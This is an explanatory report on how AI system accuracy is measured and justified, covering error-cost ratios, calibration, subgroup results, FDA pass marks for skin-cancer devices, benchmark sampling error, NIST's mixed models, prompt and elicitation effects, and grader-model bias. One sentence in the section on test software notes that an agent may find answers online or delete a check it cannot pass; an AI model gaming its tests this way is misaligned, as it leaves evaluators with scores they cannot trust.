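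Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues object on ethical grounds to any such ratio, because using one assumes that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health system. The objection is serious, but a provider cannot avoid it by reporting plain accuracy, which weights both kinds of error equally and so uses a ratio of one to one.

Neither the AI Act nor the existing standards specify which metric suits which task, or what the justification in the technical documentation must contain. A useful justification for a melanoma detector would state how many false alarms the provider accepts for each melanoma found, and why.

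### One combined score or several

Most detectors produce a numerical score for each case, and the developer chooses the cut-off above which the answer is "yes". A lower cut-off catches more cancers and raises more false alarms. Dermatology Times (2025) reports results for DermaSensor at two settings, and someone has to decide which is better. At one setting, the device found every cancer but raised many false alarms, while at the other it had a sensitivity of 86.4% and a specificity of 67.2%.

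Developers often avoid the decision by combining metrics into one figure. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it ignores true negatives. A variant has a setting, called beta, that shifts the emphasis between precision and recall. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that beta's effect is non-linear, so an inspector would struggle to tell from the final score which errors the developer prioritised. A weighted sum is easier to interpret. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, at least gives a low score, 50%, to a program that always answers "no".

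Van Calster and colleagues criticize F1 more strongly. They assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria. First, a model that outputs the true probabilities should get the best score on average, so that developers cannot raise the score by distorting them. Second, a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure that failed both criteria. Plain accuracy also fails the first criterion for most of the thresholds that doctors use.

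Reporting each metric separately gives customers and inspectors more information. The provider still has to balance the metrics when it sets a minimum for each, but others can see how it did so. The Act requires separate accuracy figures for relevant groups of people but does not explicitly require them for different metrics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that the reasoning for separate group figures applies to metrics too, and that providers should document the value judgments behind any weights.

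### When the model states its confidence

Another popular measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless lesion. It depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but even women at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for surgery.

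Calibration is the property that AUROC misses. A model is well calibrated if, of all the cases to which it assigns a 70% probability, about 70% turn out to be positive. For a model that answers questions, the same idea applies to its confidence that an answer is correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error. The tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence, finds the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

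expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, of which 850 are correct, and another 1,000 with 60% confidence, of which 600 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 10 points and zero, so the error, which is their average, is 5 points. That average doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the answers users are most likely to trust.

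*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's duties into practical checks, but lists only calibration under "accuracy and uncertainty". Calibration is not enough on its own, because a program that gave everyone in the screening example a 0.2% chance of melanoma would be perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying who has it.

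The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. It rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. Flores and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows the exact cost ratio, because it equals the average cost-weighted error over all possible ratios. Critics object that many of those ratios are absurd in medicine, so Flores and colleagues also propose a version limited to a plausible range.

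None of these formulas works well for free text. If a model writes a letter to a patient, there is no natural count of true negatives, and the letter can contain nine correct statements and a dangerous one, or leave out something important. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) advises against using net benefit as a general measure for free text or open-ended dialogue. It recommends task-specific measures, expert review, checks on whether statements can be traced to their evidence, and results from the actual workflow. A provider could, for example, count the letters with at least one harmful error and report omissions separately.

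### Averages that hide weak groups

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 people with melanoma, 900 with light skin and 100 with dark skin. The detector finds 846 cases in the first group and 54 in the second. Its overall sensitivity is 90%, but it misses nearly half the melanomas in people with dark skin. If the test set contained no one with dark skin, the overall figure would be 94% and the results would not show the problem.

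Averages can also hide differences between diseases. DermaSensor's sensitivity of 95.5% is for all the skin cancers in its main trial combined. HCPLive reports 97.8% for basal cell carcinoma, which rarely spreads, and 90.2% for melanoma, the most dangerous of the three types tested.

The usual remedy is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups the same in each part of the data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics at once. Two sexes, three age bands and three skin types make 18 combinations, so a test set with 200 melanomas would average only about 11 per combination. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that developers often match the proportions of each characteristic only separately, and may then overlook poor results for a combination such as Black women. The choice of characteristics is also partly a value judgment, because it determines which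 groups' poor results can be detected.

Pictures from different cameras may also need separate results. If the data include several pictures of one patient, the developer should probably put them all in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the score may not show how well the system handles new patients. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document how they selected the test data, which groups they stratified by and how they estimated the uncertainty.

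### What to compare the score with

Once the provider has its results, it must decide whether they are good enough. Human performance is an obvious pass mark, but it varies widely. *Introduction and Panel Overview* (Chen and Bai, 2022), a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), includes published sensitivities for melanoma among primary-care doctors that range from 2.9% to 98%. For its main trial, DermaSensor based its goal of 90% on dermatologists' published results, while the primary-care doctors in the trial reached 83.0%. In the study that Healio reports, the device's sensitivity was 90% and the doctors' was only 40%. However, the device's specificity was 60.7%, compared with 84.8% for the doctors, so whether it performed better overall depends on how serious a false alarm is.

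The pass mark also depends on the system's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists check high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to spot a suspicious mole. Software that replaces the dermatologists should outperform them, but a lower score may be enough if it only supports the general practitioners.

A provider can also compare its system with an existing tool. In the United States, for example, a manufacturer can get many medium-risk medical devices cleared by showing that they are as safe and effective as one already on the market. This is practical, but the new product inherits any weakness in the old benchmark.

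For a completely new procedure, there may be nothing to compare with, and the provider has to start from expected harm. This approach is the most direct and the most openly political. In the screening example, the provider would ask whether 20 missed melanomas and 9,980 needless follow-ups per 100,000 people are acceptable.

The AI Act's recitals refer to the generally acknowledged state of the art. This standard prevents a provider from selling a system clearly worse than people in its field expect. But if every product in a field is poor, the best of them may still be too inaccurate to use.

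### Who should set the number?

In July 2022 the FDA asked an expert panel about fixed pass marks for skin-cancer devices of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for melanoma, and 80% on both for the two other common skin cancers. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2022), the panel instead favoured judging a device by whether it improves the doctor's performance or benefits patients. It also wanted higher marks for devices that work without a doctor.

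People who want regulators to set the pass mark argue that a vague requirement protects nobody. The National Center for Health Research, an American non-profit, criticised the FDA's proposal for requiring "acceptable" sensitivity and specificity without defining an acceptable level of either. A public pass mark also makes products easier to compare, and the officials who set it answer to the public for the deaths and needless biopsies it allows.

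Other commenters told the FDA that no single set of targets would suit every device and use. Van Calster and colleagues make a related argument against minimum sensitivities such as "at least 90%", because the number of false alarms per case found also depends on specificity and prevalence. In the screening example, a detector with 90% specificity raises 55 false alarms per melanoma found, and one with the same sensitivity but 50% specificity raises 277. The provider knows the device, and the hospital knows its patients and how many biopsies it can handle, but a regulator may know none of this.

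The final order, in the Federal Register's *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices for Melanoma* (2026), is a compromise. A device must reach 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread, unless the manufacturer gives a clinical reason for a lower figure. The order sets no minimum specificity but requires a clinical justification for the reported value. Doctors must also be more accurate with the device than without it. This last rule matters because a device could reach 100% sensitivity by flagging every lesion. Manufacturers must analyse results by age, body site and skin type, and publish performance for relevant groups on the label.

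The panel wanted all skin types studied but was willing to let some devices onto the market before the data were complete. Some members feared that companies would then lose interest in collecting data from people with darker skin, according to the FDA (2022) minutes. The final order requires manufacturers to collect data on a device's performance after it goes on sale, unless the FDA decides that the earlier data are sufficient.

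Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even task-specific standards will settle the value judgments. But the FDA could set a number because its order covers a narrow case: trained doctors who use a device for a second opinion on lesions they already find suspicious. European authorities could do the same for one product type at a time, with a minimum standard for the most harmful error and a duty to justify the rest. Hospitals and other users would still need to calculate precision for their own population, since an approved device that is useful in a cancer clinic could produce too many false alarms in a general screening programme.

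## Sampling error and what a score says about unseen questions

A pass mark such as 90% sensitivity is useful only if testers can measure sensitivity precisely enough to tell whether a detector meets it. A detector that finds 45 of 50 melanomas scores exactly 90%, but the same detector could easily find 42 or 48 of another 50 melanomas and score 84% or 96%. This variation is called sampling error, and it affects every benchmark because every benchmark contains a limited number of cases.

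### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

NIST addressed the problem in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, published in February 2026. The report formally distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions, from generalized accuracy, which is accuracy on all similar questions.

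The share of correct answers is usually the best estimate of both benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, but the uncertainty differs. For benchmark accuracy the questions are fixed, so the only uncertainty is whether the model would answer them the same way again. If it always gives the same answers, a single run measures benchmark accuracy exactly. The estimate of generalized accuracy also depends on which questions happened to be in the test, and asking the same questions again cannot remove that uncertainty.

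Whether benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy matters depends on the purpose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are all public. A learner only needs to answer those questions, so benchmark accuracy is enough. A laboratory that wants a model to help with its chemistry needs generalized accuracy, because its own questions won't be in the benchmark. According to NIST's summary of the findings, *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the claim that one model did better on the test is well supported, but the claim that it is better at similar questions is not.

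Testers confuse these two sources of uncertainty and so report margins of error that are too small or too large. Some run a benchmark several times and report the spread of the totals as their margin of error. Wang, a researcher at Meta, criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a test of computer tasks, for doing this, because the spread reflects only the model's inconsistency and leaves out the choice of questions. Others apply the usual textbook formula to benchmark accuracy, which overstates the uncertainty.

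### The simple standard error

The textbook formula gives the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true one:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the share of correct answers and *n* is the number of questions. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198), or about 2.8 percentage points. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 5.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. If someone drew many sets of 198 questions from the same population and calculated an interval for each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's generalized accuracy.

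Because *n* is under a square root, halving the interval takes four times as many questions, in this case 792.

The formula is much older than language models, and Meta's Llama 3 technical report had already used it for confidence intervals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, combined it with several refinements from the social sciences, and Wang's study builds on that work. Miller treats a benchmark's questions as if they were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of possible questions.

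The formula fails on small tests. If a model answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly, *p* is 1 and the standard error is zero, which implies that the model never makes mistakes. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the formula on fewer than a few hundred questions. When they tested it on simulated results with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that free software can calculate. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 80% on GPQA-Diamond, it runs from 73.9% to 85.0%, which is close to the interval from the standard-error formula.

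### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A answers 166 of the 198 questions correctly and model B answers 158. Their scores are 83.8% and 79.8%, with standard errors of 2.6 and 2.9 points. If each model had faced a separate sample of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.6² + 2.9²), or 3.9 points. The 4.0-point gap is about one standard error, so two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time.

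But both models answered the same questions, so a tester can compare them one question at a time:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 157 | 9 |
| A wrong | 1 | 31 |

On 188 questions the models were both right or both wrong, so those questions don't help show which is better. Of the other ten, A got nine right and B got one. If the models were equally good, each of the ten would be like a coin toss. Ten tosses can fall in 1,024 ways, and in 22 of them one side comes up at least nine times. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is therefore 22 ÷ 1,024, or about 0.02. Researchers usually treat anything below 0.05 as statistically significant, so the evidence that A is better is fairly good.

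Pairing helps because both models tend to miss the same questions, and this shared difficulty cancels out when one result is subtracted from the other. How much it helps depends on how closely the models agree. Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that, on many benchmarks with one answer per question, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as that of a single model's score. On GPQA-Diamond, this would mean about 32 questions on which only one of the two models is right. If A were right on 20 of these and B on 12, the gap would still be four points, but equally accurate models would produce a result at least that uneven with a probability of about 0.22. The example with ten such questions is therefore unusually favourable, and a reader who sees only "83.8%" and "79.8%" on a leaderboard cannot tell which case applies.

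Error bars on the leaderboard would not solve this. A's interval runs from about 79% to 89% and B's from 74% to 85%, so they overlap even though the paired test separates the models. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against judging by overlap and recommends intervals for the differences between models. These intervals also need a correction when there are many models. A table of 22 models contains 231 pairs, and even if all the models were equally good, about 12 pairs would have p-values below 0.05 by chance.

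### Asking the same question more than once

A language model may get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Miller therefore divides the uncertainty into two parts, where *K* is the number of answers the tester collects for each question:

(standard error)² = (variation between questions + inconsistency on the same question ÷ K) ÷ n

Collecting more answers per question reduces only the second part. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly across the questions, from 0% on the hardest to 100% on the easiest. Collecting two answers per question instead of one reduces the squared standard error by a third, and collecting four reduces it by half. The reduction can't exceed two thirds, however many answers are collected.

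Counting ten answers to each of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions would be a mistake. For a model with 80% accuracy, the simple formula would give a standard error of 0.9 points. But if the model always repeats its answers, the nine extra answers to each question add no information, and the standard error for generalized accuracy is still 2.8 points.

Miller advises against another shortcut, turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are. At a temperature of zero, the model always gets a true-or-false question right if it would otherwise have a 60% chance of doing so, and always gets it wrong if it would have a 40% chance. Its answers to each question stop varying, but its average scores differ more from question to question. In Miller's example the two effects cancel exactly, so the overall score is no more precise, and the tester has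 measured a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

Repeated answers work best together with pairing. Wang calculated the smallest significant gap between two typical models on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, when both solve about half of them:

| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
| Separate samples, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Separate samples, many answers averaged | 8 points |
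| Same problems, one answer each | 8 points |
| Same problems, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

Pairing removes most of the variation in difficulty, so inconsistency makes up most of what remains, and averaging removes that.

Testers can use the same mathematics to decide how many questions they need. Miller estimates that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a real gap of three points 80% of the time, if inconsistency plays no part. Miller makes a small slip, however, by assuming a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores but using a variance that corresponds to one third. With 0.5, the benchmark would need about 730 questions. For 198 questions, Miller finds that collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap a tester can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points, or from about 12.9 to 6.8 without the slip. Either way, a test of that size,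 such as GPQA-Diamond, cannot reliably separate models a few points apart unless they agree on nearly every question.

### Questions that come in groups

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may contain the same problem in ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten about different passages.

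Miller recommends the clustered standard error, which grows when answers within a group tend to be right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading benchmark, the simple standard error for an Anthropic model was 0.44 points and the clustered one was 1.34, about three times as large. The score was therefore about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading benchmark, clustering increased the standard error by only 10%.

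Qiu (2026) measured the effect directly in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. The paper used GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark in which each template, such as a word problem about shopping, produces many variants. Qiu gave a small mathematics model 64 attempts at each problem and used the results to simulate thousands of 100-problem tests. Scores typically varied by 2.7 points from one test to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was almost equally wide in both cases, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% of the time with ten.

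With so few groups, even methods designed for clusters struggle, because ten templates give little idea of how much templates vary. One such method contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu's solution is to estimate the similarity within groups from earlier test results and to widen the ordinary interval by a standard factor from survey research:

widening factor = √(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of questions per group and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike the questions in a group are, from 0 for unrelated questions to 1 for effectively copies. For the mathematics templates *ρ* was 0.74, so with ten variants per template the interval must be 2.8 times as wide. With this correction, the intervals contained the true score at least 93% of the time.

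Grouping matters less when the questions within a group differ more. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, *ρ* was only about 0.04. Even so, Qiu estimates that 40 tasks from two projects provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

### How NIST's mixed model works

The methods so far start from averages. NIST recommends that evaluators also consider a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), an equation for the chance that a particular AI model answers a particular question correctly. Other sciences use GLMMs routinely, but AI evaluators rarely do. In its simplest form, the equation is:

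log-odds of a correct answer = model effect + item effect

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4 to 1. The log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0% and 100%. Suppose a strong model has odds of 4 to 1 on an average question and a weaker one has odds of 1 to 1. If a hard question divides both models' odds by four, the strong model's chance of success falls from 80% to 50%, and the weaker model's falls from 50% to 20%.

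The equation is "mixed" because it gives each AI model a fixed number but treats the item effects as random draws from a bell curve. The software estimates the width of that curve, which lets the evaluator generalise, since a new question would be another draw from it. To estimate generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages the AI model's chance of success over the whole curve. The result can differ considerably from the model's chance on an average question. If the item effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, a model with an 80% chance on an average question has a generalized accuracy of about 70%, because harder questions lower its chance of success by more than easier ones raise it.

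When a model answers each question several times, the method can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A model could score 83% on two 100-question tests by always getting the same 83 questions right on one and having an 83% chance of getting each question right on the other. The results would look alike after a single run, but repeated runs would reveal the difference. NIST found a milder version of this in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A set of models averaged roughly 83% both on "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and on "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. On the penguin task, the models answered each question more consistently, but their results varied more between questions. A tester with a larger budget should therefore probably add more questions to the penguin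 task and more attempts per question to Formal Fallacies.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual test of general knowledge. On GPQA-Diamond, the different methods gave similar accuracy estimates but margins of error that varied. For generalized accuracy, the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging repeated answers gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, the simple formula's intervals were much wider than necessary.

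The estimated item effects also show that chemistry was harder for the 22 models than physics or biology. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. Questions marked "hard undergraduate", "hard graduate" and "expert" all had about the same median difficulty. NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. An evaluator who used the labels to build an easier and a harder version of the test could get two versions of equal difficulty.

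The narrower intervals depend on stronger assumptions. The item effects must roughly follow the bell curve and be independent of one another, but the effects of related questions are not independent. The simple equation also assumes that a hard question divides every model's odds of answering correctly by the same number. In practice, one model may be good at chemistry and poor at physics, while another is the reverse. NIST notes that evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data. Arawjo adds that the NIST analysis covers only answers marked right or wrong, not partial marks, and that its methods are of limited use on very small benchmarks.

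### The link to exam theory

Designers of school and university exams have used a similar equation for decades. In item response theory, the chance that a person answers a question correctly depends on the person's ability and the question's properties. The simplest version, the Rasch model of 1960, also adds an ability and an easiness on the log-odds scale. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a statistical review, explains that many such models are special cases of GLMMs. Historically, exam designers wanted to measure individuals, while users of GLMMs mostly wanted to explain what influences an outcome.

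More elaborate versions give each question a "discrimination", which describes how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. Two AI systems that answer the same number of questions correctly on the same test receive the same ability estimate in the Rasch model, but may receive different estimates when discrimination is included. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for evaluations based on an explicit theory of capability, warns that such differences can mislead readers who assume that "ability" means accuracy. For the declarations that the AI Act requires, the share of correct answers is probably the safer choice, because customers can understand it without knowing the statistical model.

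Another extension deals with models that have different strengths. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes a method that places AI models and questions on a shared map. The closer a model is to a question on the map, the more likely it is to answer correctly, given the model's overall performance and the question's easiness.

Wang is more sceptical of item response theory for language models and cites two earlier studies in which it worked poorly. When models answer inconsistently, a surprising result on one question may be due to chance, so a few answers are not enough to judge whether the question is faulty.

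### Few benchmark papers report uncertainty

Most of these methods are old, and the simplest take a few lines of code, but researchers seldom use them. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Arawjo found that two popular commercial evaluation tools, Weave and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty.

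Readers can calculate the simple standard error from the score and the number of questions. A paired test requires both models' marks on each question, and fitting a mixed-effects model requires the marks of many AI models. Every benchmark run produces marks for each question, but testers usually discard them after calculating the total. If testers published them, readers could do more of the calculations themselves.

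*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that publishing a model's results on each question should become the norm. Its research team built OpenEval, a public archive with more than 10.7 million answers by 444 models to over 160,000 questions, all in one format. Each record includes the exact input the model received and the test settings, so others can check whether two results are comparable. With such data, researchers can find faulty questions and see whether a rising average score reflects better models or an easier test. In a study of SWE-bench, Qiu used the published task results of ten earlier systems to predict how much less precise a test would be if its tasks came from only a few projects. The predictions were usually accurate to within a few percent.

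The main objections are the extra work and the risk that published questions will end up in training data. A common format and automatic conversion reduce the work. Publishing the questions does carry that risk, but a paired test needs only an ID number for each question and a mark for each answer, so the owner of a secret test could publish those and keep the questions private.

### Which unseen questions?

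Even if the sampling error is calculated perfectly, a score generalises only to questions like those in the test. On the income-tax benchmark, using 20,000 questions instead of 200 would shrink the 95% interval from about plus or minus 4.8 points to plus or minus half a point, but if every question concerned people on a salary, the score still wouldn't measure accuracy on landlords' questions.

Miller's formulas depend on a super-population of questions, but usually no such pool exists. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their questions at random from a defined set, and only 7.0% drew all of them that way. Another 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data, and a further 27.0% did so in part. The review gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so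 a model's score there does not predict how it would handle larger numbers. A standard error calculated from AIME applies only to other problems written under the same rule.

Adding more questions of the same kind also does not reduce error from other sources, such as the prompt and the grader. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that use software and tools to complete tasks in several steps. It measured the reliability of model rankings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise it by at most about 0.10. Most of the remaining uncertainty came from the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, because each benchmark had been run with only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks helped much more, raising the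 projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Hardy and colleagues caution that their results extend only to tasks and benchmarks similar to those they studied, not to every real use.

A tester who knows where a system will be used can avoid part of this problem. The tax office could randomly select 200 of the letters it received from the public last year and have an adviser check the model's replies. The interval would then describe the model's accuracy on a real population, all of last year's letters.

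## Prompts, graders and answer keys

The interval for the tax office's 200 letters would cover only the chance involved in which letters were selected. Someone also has to write the prompt, choose the model's settings, run the test and mark the replies. Each of these steps can change the score even when the model stays the same.

### Prompt wording and answer format

A model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test can depend on formatting that a person would hardly notice, such as whether the options are labelled A to D or 1 to 4, or whether a colon or a line break comes before the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only such details and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of a Llama 2 model. That is an extreme result from a small, old model, and the effect is probably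 much smaller on current models, but it has not disappeared. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises tests in which recent AI agents often handled technical faults such as timeouts well but failed when a request was reworded without changing its meaning.

A clumsy prompt usually lowers the score, because the model misreads the task or gives a correct answer in a format the grader doesn't recognize. Picking the best prompt after seeing the results raises it. Suppose a tester tries ten equally good prompts, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 3 points too high.

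The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report the score on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent testers completed in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends three separate sets. A tester explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompt and settings on 70–80% of the questions, and reports the result on the remaining 20–30%.

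Splitting a small benchmark into tuning questions and final-score questions makes the final score much less precise. If a tester held back 50 of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions for the final score, the margin of error at 80% accuracy would grow from about 5.6 to 11 points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. For a small test, it would often be better to tune on questions from another source and use the whole benchmark for the final score.

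### Tools, reasoning effort and number of attempts

Elicitation is the choice of prompts, tools and settings used to bring out what a model can do. Better elicitation usually raises the score, sometimes by more than a new generation of models would. Changing only the effort setting raised Claude Opus 5.5's score on Artificial Analysis' index from 35 to 58, and tools added about eight points to Claude Mythos Preview's score on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain from extra reasoning varies by field and can be especially large in advanced mathematics, according to the International Network.

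The number of attempts can matter even more, depending on how the tester combines them. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, and its attempts are independent. With five attempts per question, a tester could report any of these figures:

| A question counts as solved if | Score |
|---|---|
| (average over all attempts) | 70% |
| most of the five attempts are correct | 84% |
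| at least one attempt is correct ("pass@5") | 99.8% |
| all five attempts are correct | 17% |

In practice the figures lie closer together, because a model reliably answers some questions correctly and fails others every time. Still, a reader needs to know the scoring rule to interpret the score. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can run five programs and keep the one that works, but it would be useless to someone who receives five letters about a tax penalty and cannot tell which is right.

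### The software that runs the test

In 2023 the AI company Hugging Face investigated why published MMLU scores for a Llama model with 65 billion parameters differed so much. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* reported that the model scored 63.7% with one testing program and 48.8% with another on the same questions. The first program checked which letter the model produced, while the second compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full text of each option. Both methods are defensible, but the 15-point gap was larger than the gap between many competing models.

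The company that hosts a model can also affect its score. To save money, a host may store the model's parameters less precisely or limit how much text the model can read at once, and either can make it perform worse. The International Network therefore advises testers to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is sensible, but testers should check for mistakes just as carefully when their results match the developer's. If they debug only low scores, their final results will tend to confirm the developer's figures.

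In tests of AI customer-service agents, a second language model often plays the customer. *Measurement Without Validity* describes a study that compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would fix the scores.

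Loopholes in the software raise scores. An agent with internet access may find the answers online, and one with control over its test environment may delete a check it cannot pass.

### When a language model marks the answers

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test. For longer answers, many testers use a grader model, also called an "LLM judge". They send it the question, the tested model's reply and either a reference answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for each mark. The grader returns a verdict, and a program adds up the verdicts. Some testers instead show the grader two replies and ask which is better.

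Grader models have biases of their own. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured several in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*:

- Position: when the researchers swapped the order of two replies, GPT-4 gave the same verdict only 65% of the time.
- Length: the researchers padded replies with a reworded copy of their own content. Two weaker graders preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%.
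- Own style: GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10 points higher than human judges did, although the data were too limited to prove favouritism.

Those graders are long obsolete, and the difference between GPT-4 and the weaker ones suggests that crude tricks, at least, work less well on better models. A tester can deal with position bias by running each comparison twice, with the order of the replies swapped, and counting a win only if the verdicts agree. Favouritism is harder to remove, though using graders from several companies helps unless they all favour the same kinds of reply.

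Simple grading programs also make errors. A program that requires an exact match rejects correct answers written in a slightly different form, which lowers the score. Other programs pass responses that should fail. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an audit of ten popular agent benchmarks that found flawed scoring in seven. On a set of airline-booking tasks, an agent that did nothing passed 38%. Some of the customers' requests broke the airline's rules, so the correct outcome for those tasks was an unchanged database, and the program could not distinguish a proper refusal from no response.

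### Checking the grader with Cohen's kappa

To check a grader model, a tester has a person mark a random sample of the same replies and compares the two sets of marks. Suppose a tax adviser and a grader model both mark 200 replies:

| | Adviser: correct | Adviser: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grader model: correct | 168 | 16 |
| Grader model: wrong | 4 | 12 |

They agree on 180 replies, or 90%. This sounds good, but a grader that accepted every reply without reading it would agree with the adviser 86% of the time, because 172 of the 200 replies are correct. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

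κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The adviser accepts 86% of the replies and the grader model accepts 92%. If they marked independently at those rates, both would accept 0.86 × 0.92 = 79.1% of the replies and both would reject 0.14 × 0.08 = 1.1%, so they would agree on 80.2% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.900 − 0.802) ÷ (1 − 0.802), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement. The grader that accepts everything gets 0, which means it agrees with the adviser no more often than it would by chance.

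Kappa doesn't show the direction of the errors. This grader model accepts 16 of the 28 wrong replies, so it gives the tested model 92%, while the adviser gives it 86%. A tester should publish the whole table, or at least both scores, alongside kappa.

Many AI researchers use a scale on which 0.49 counts as "moderate" agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* objects that the scale was designed for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI. The paper proposes minimums of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scoring safety or bias, and 0.80 for results that decide whether a company may deploy a system. These minimums apply to Krippendorff's alpha, a more general measure that gives almost the same value in this example. The two higher minimums are the paper's own proposals and are partly a matter of convention.

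Cohen's kappa requires the same two raters to mark every item, so it suits a comparison between one adviser and one grader model. For a changing pool of graders, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha is more suitable. *Measurement Without Validity* surveyed 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected measure of agreement. The author chose the papers to cover known types of failure, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field.

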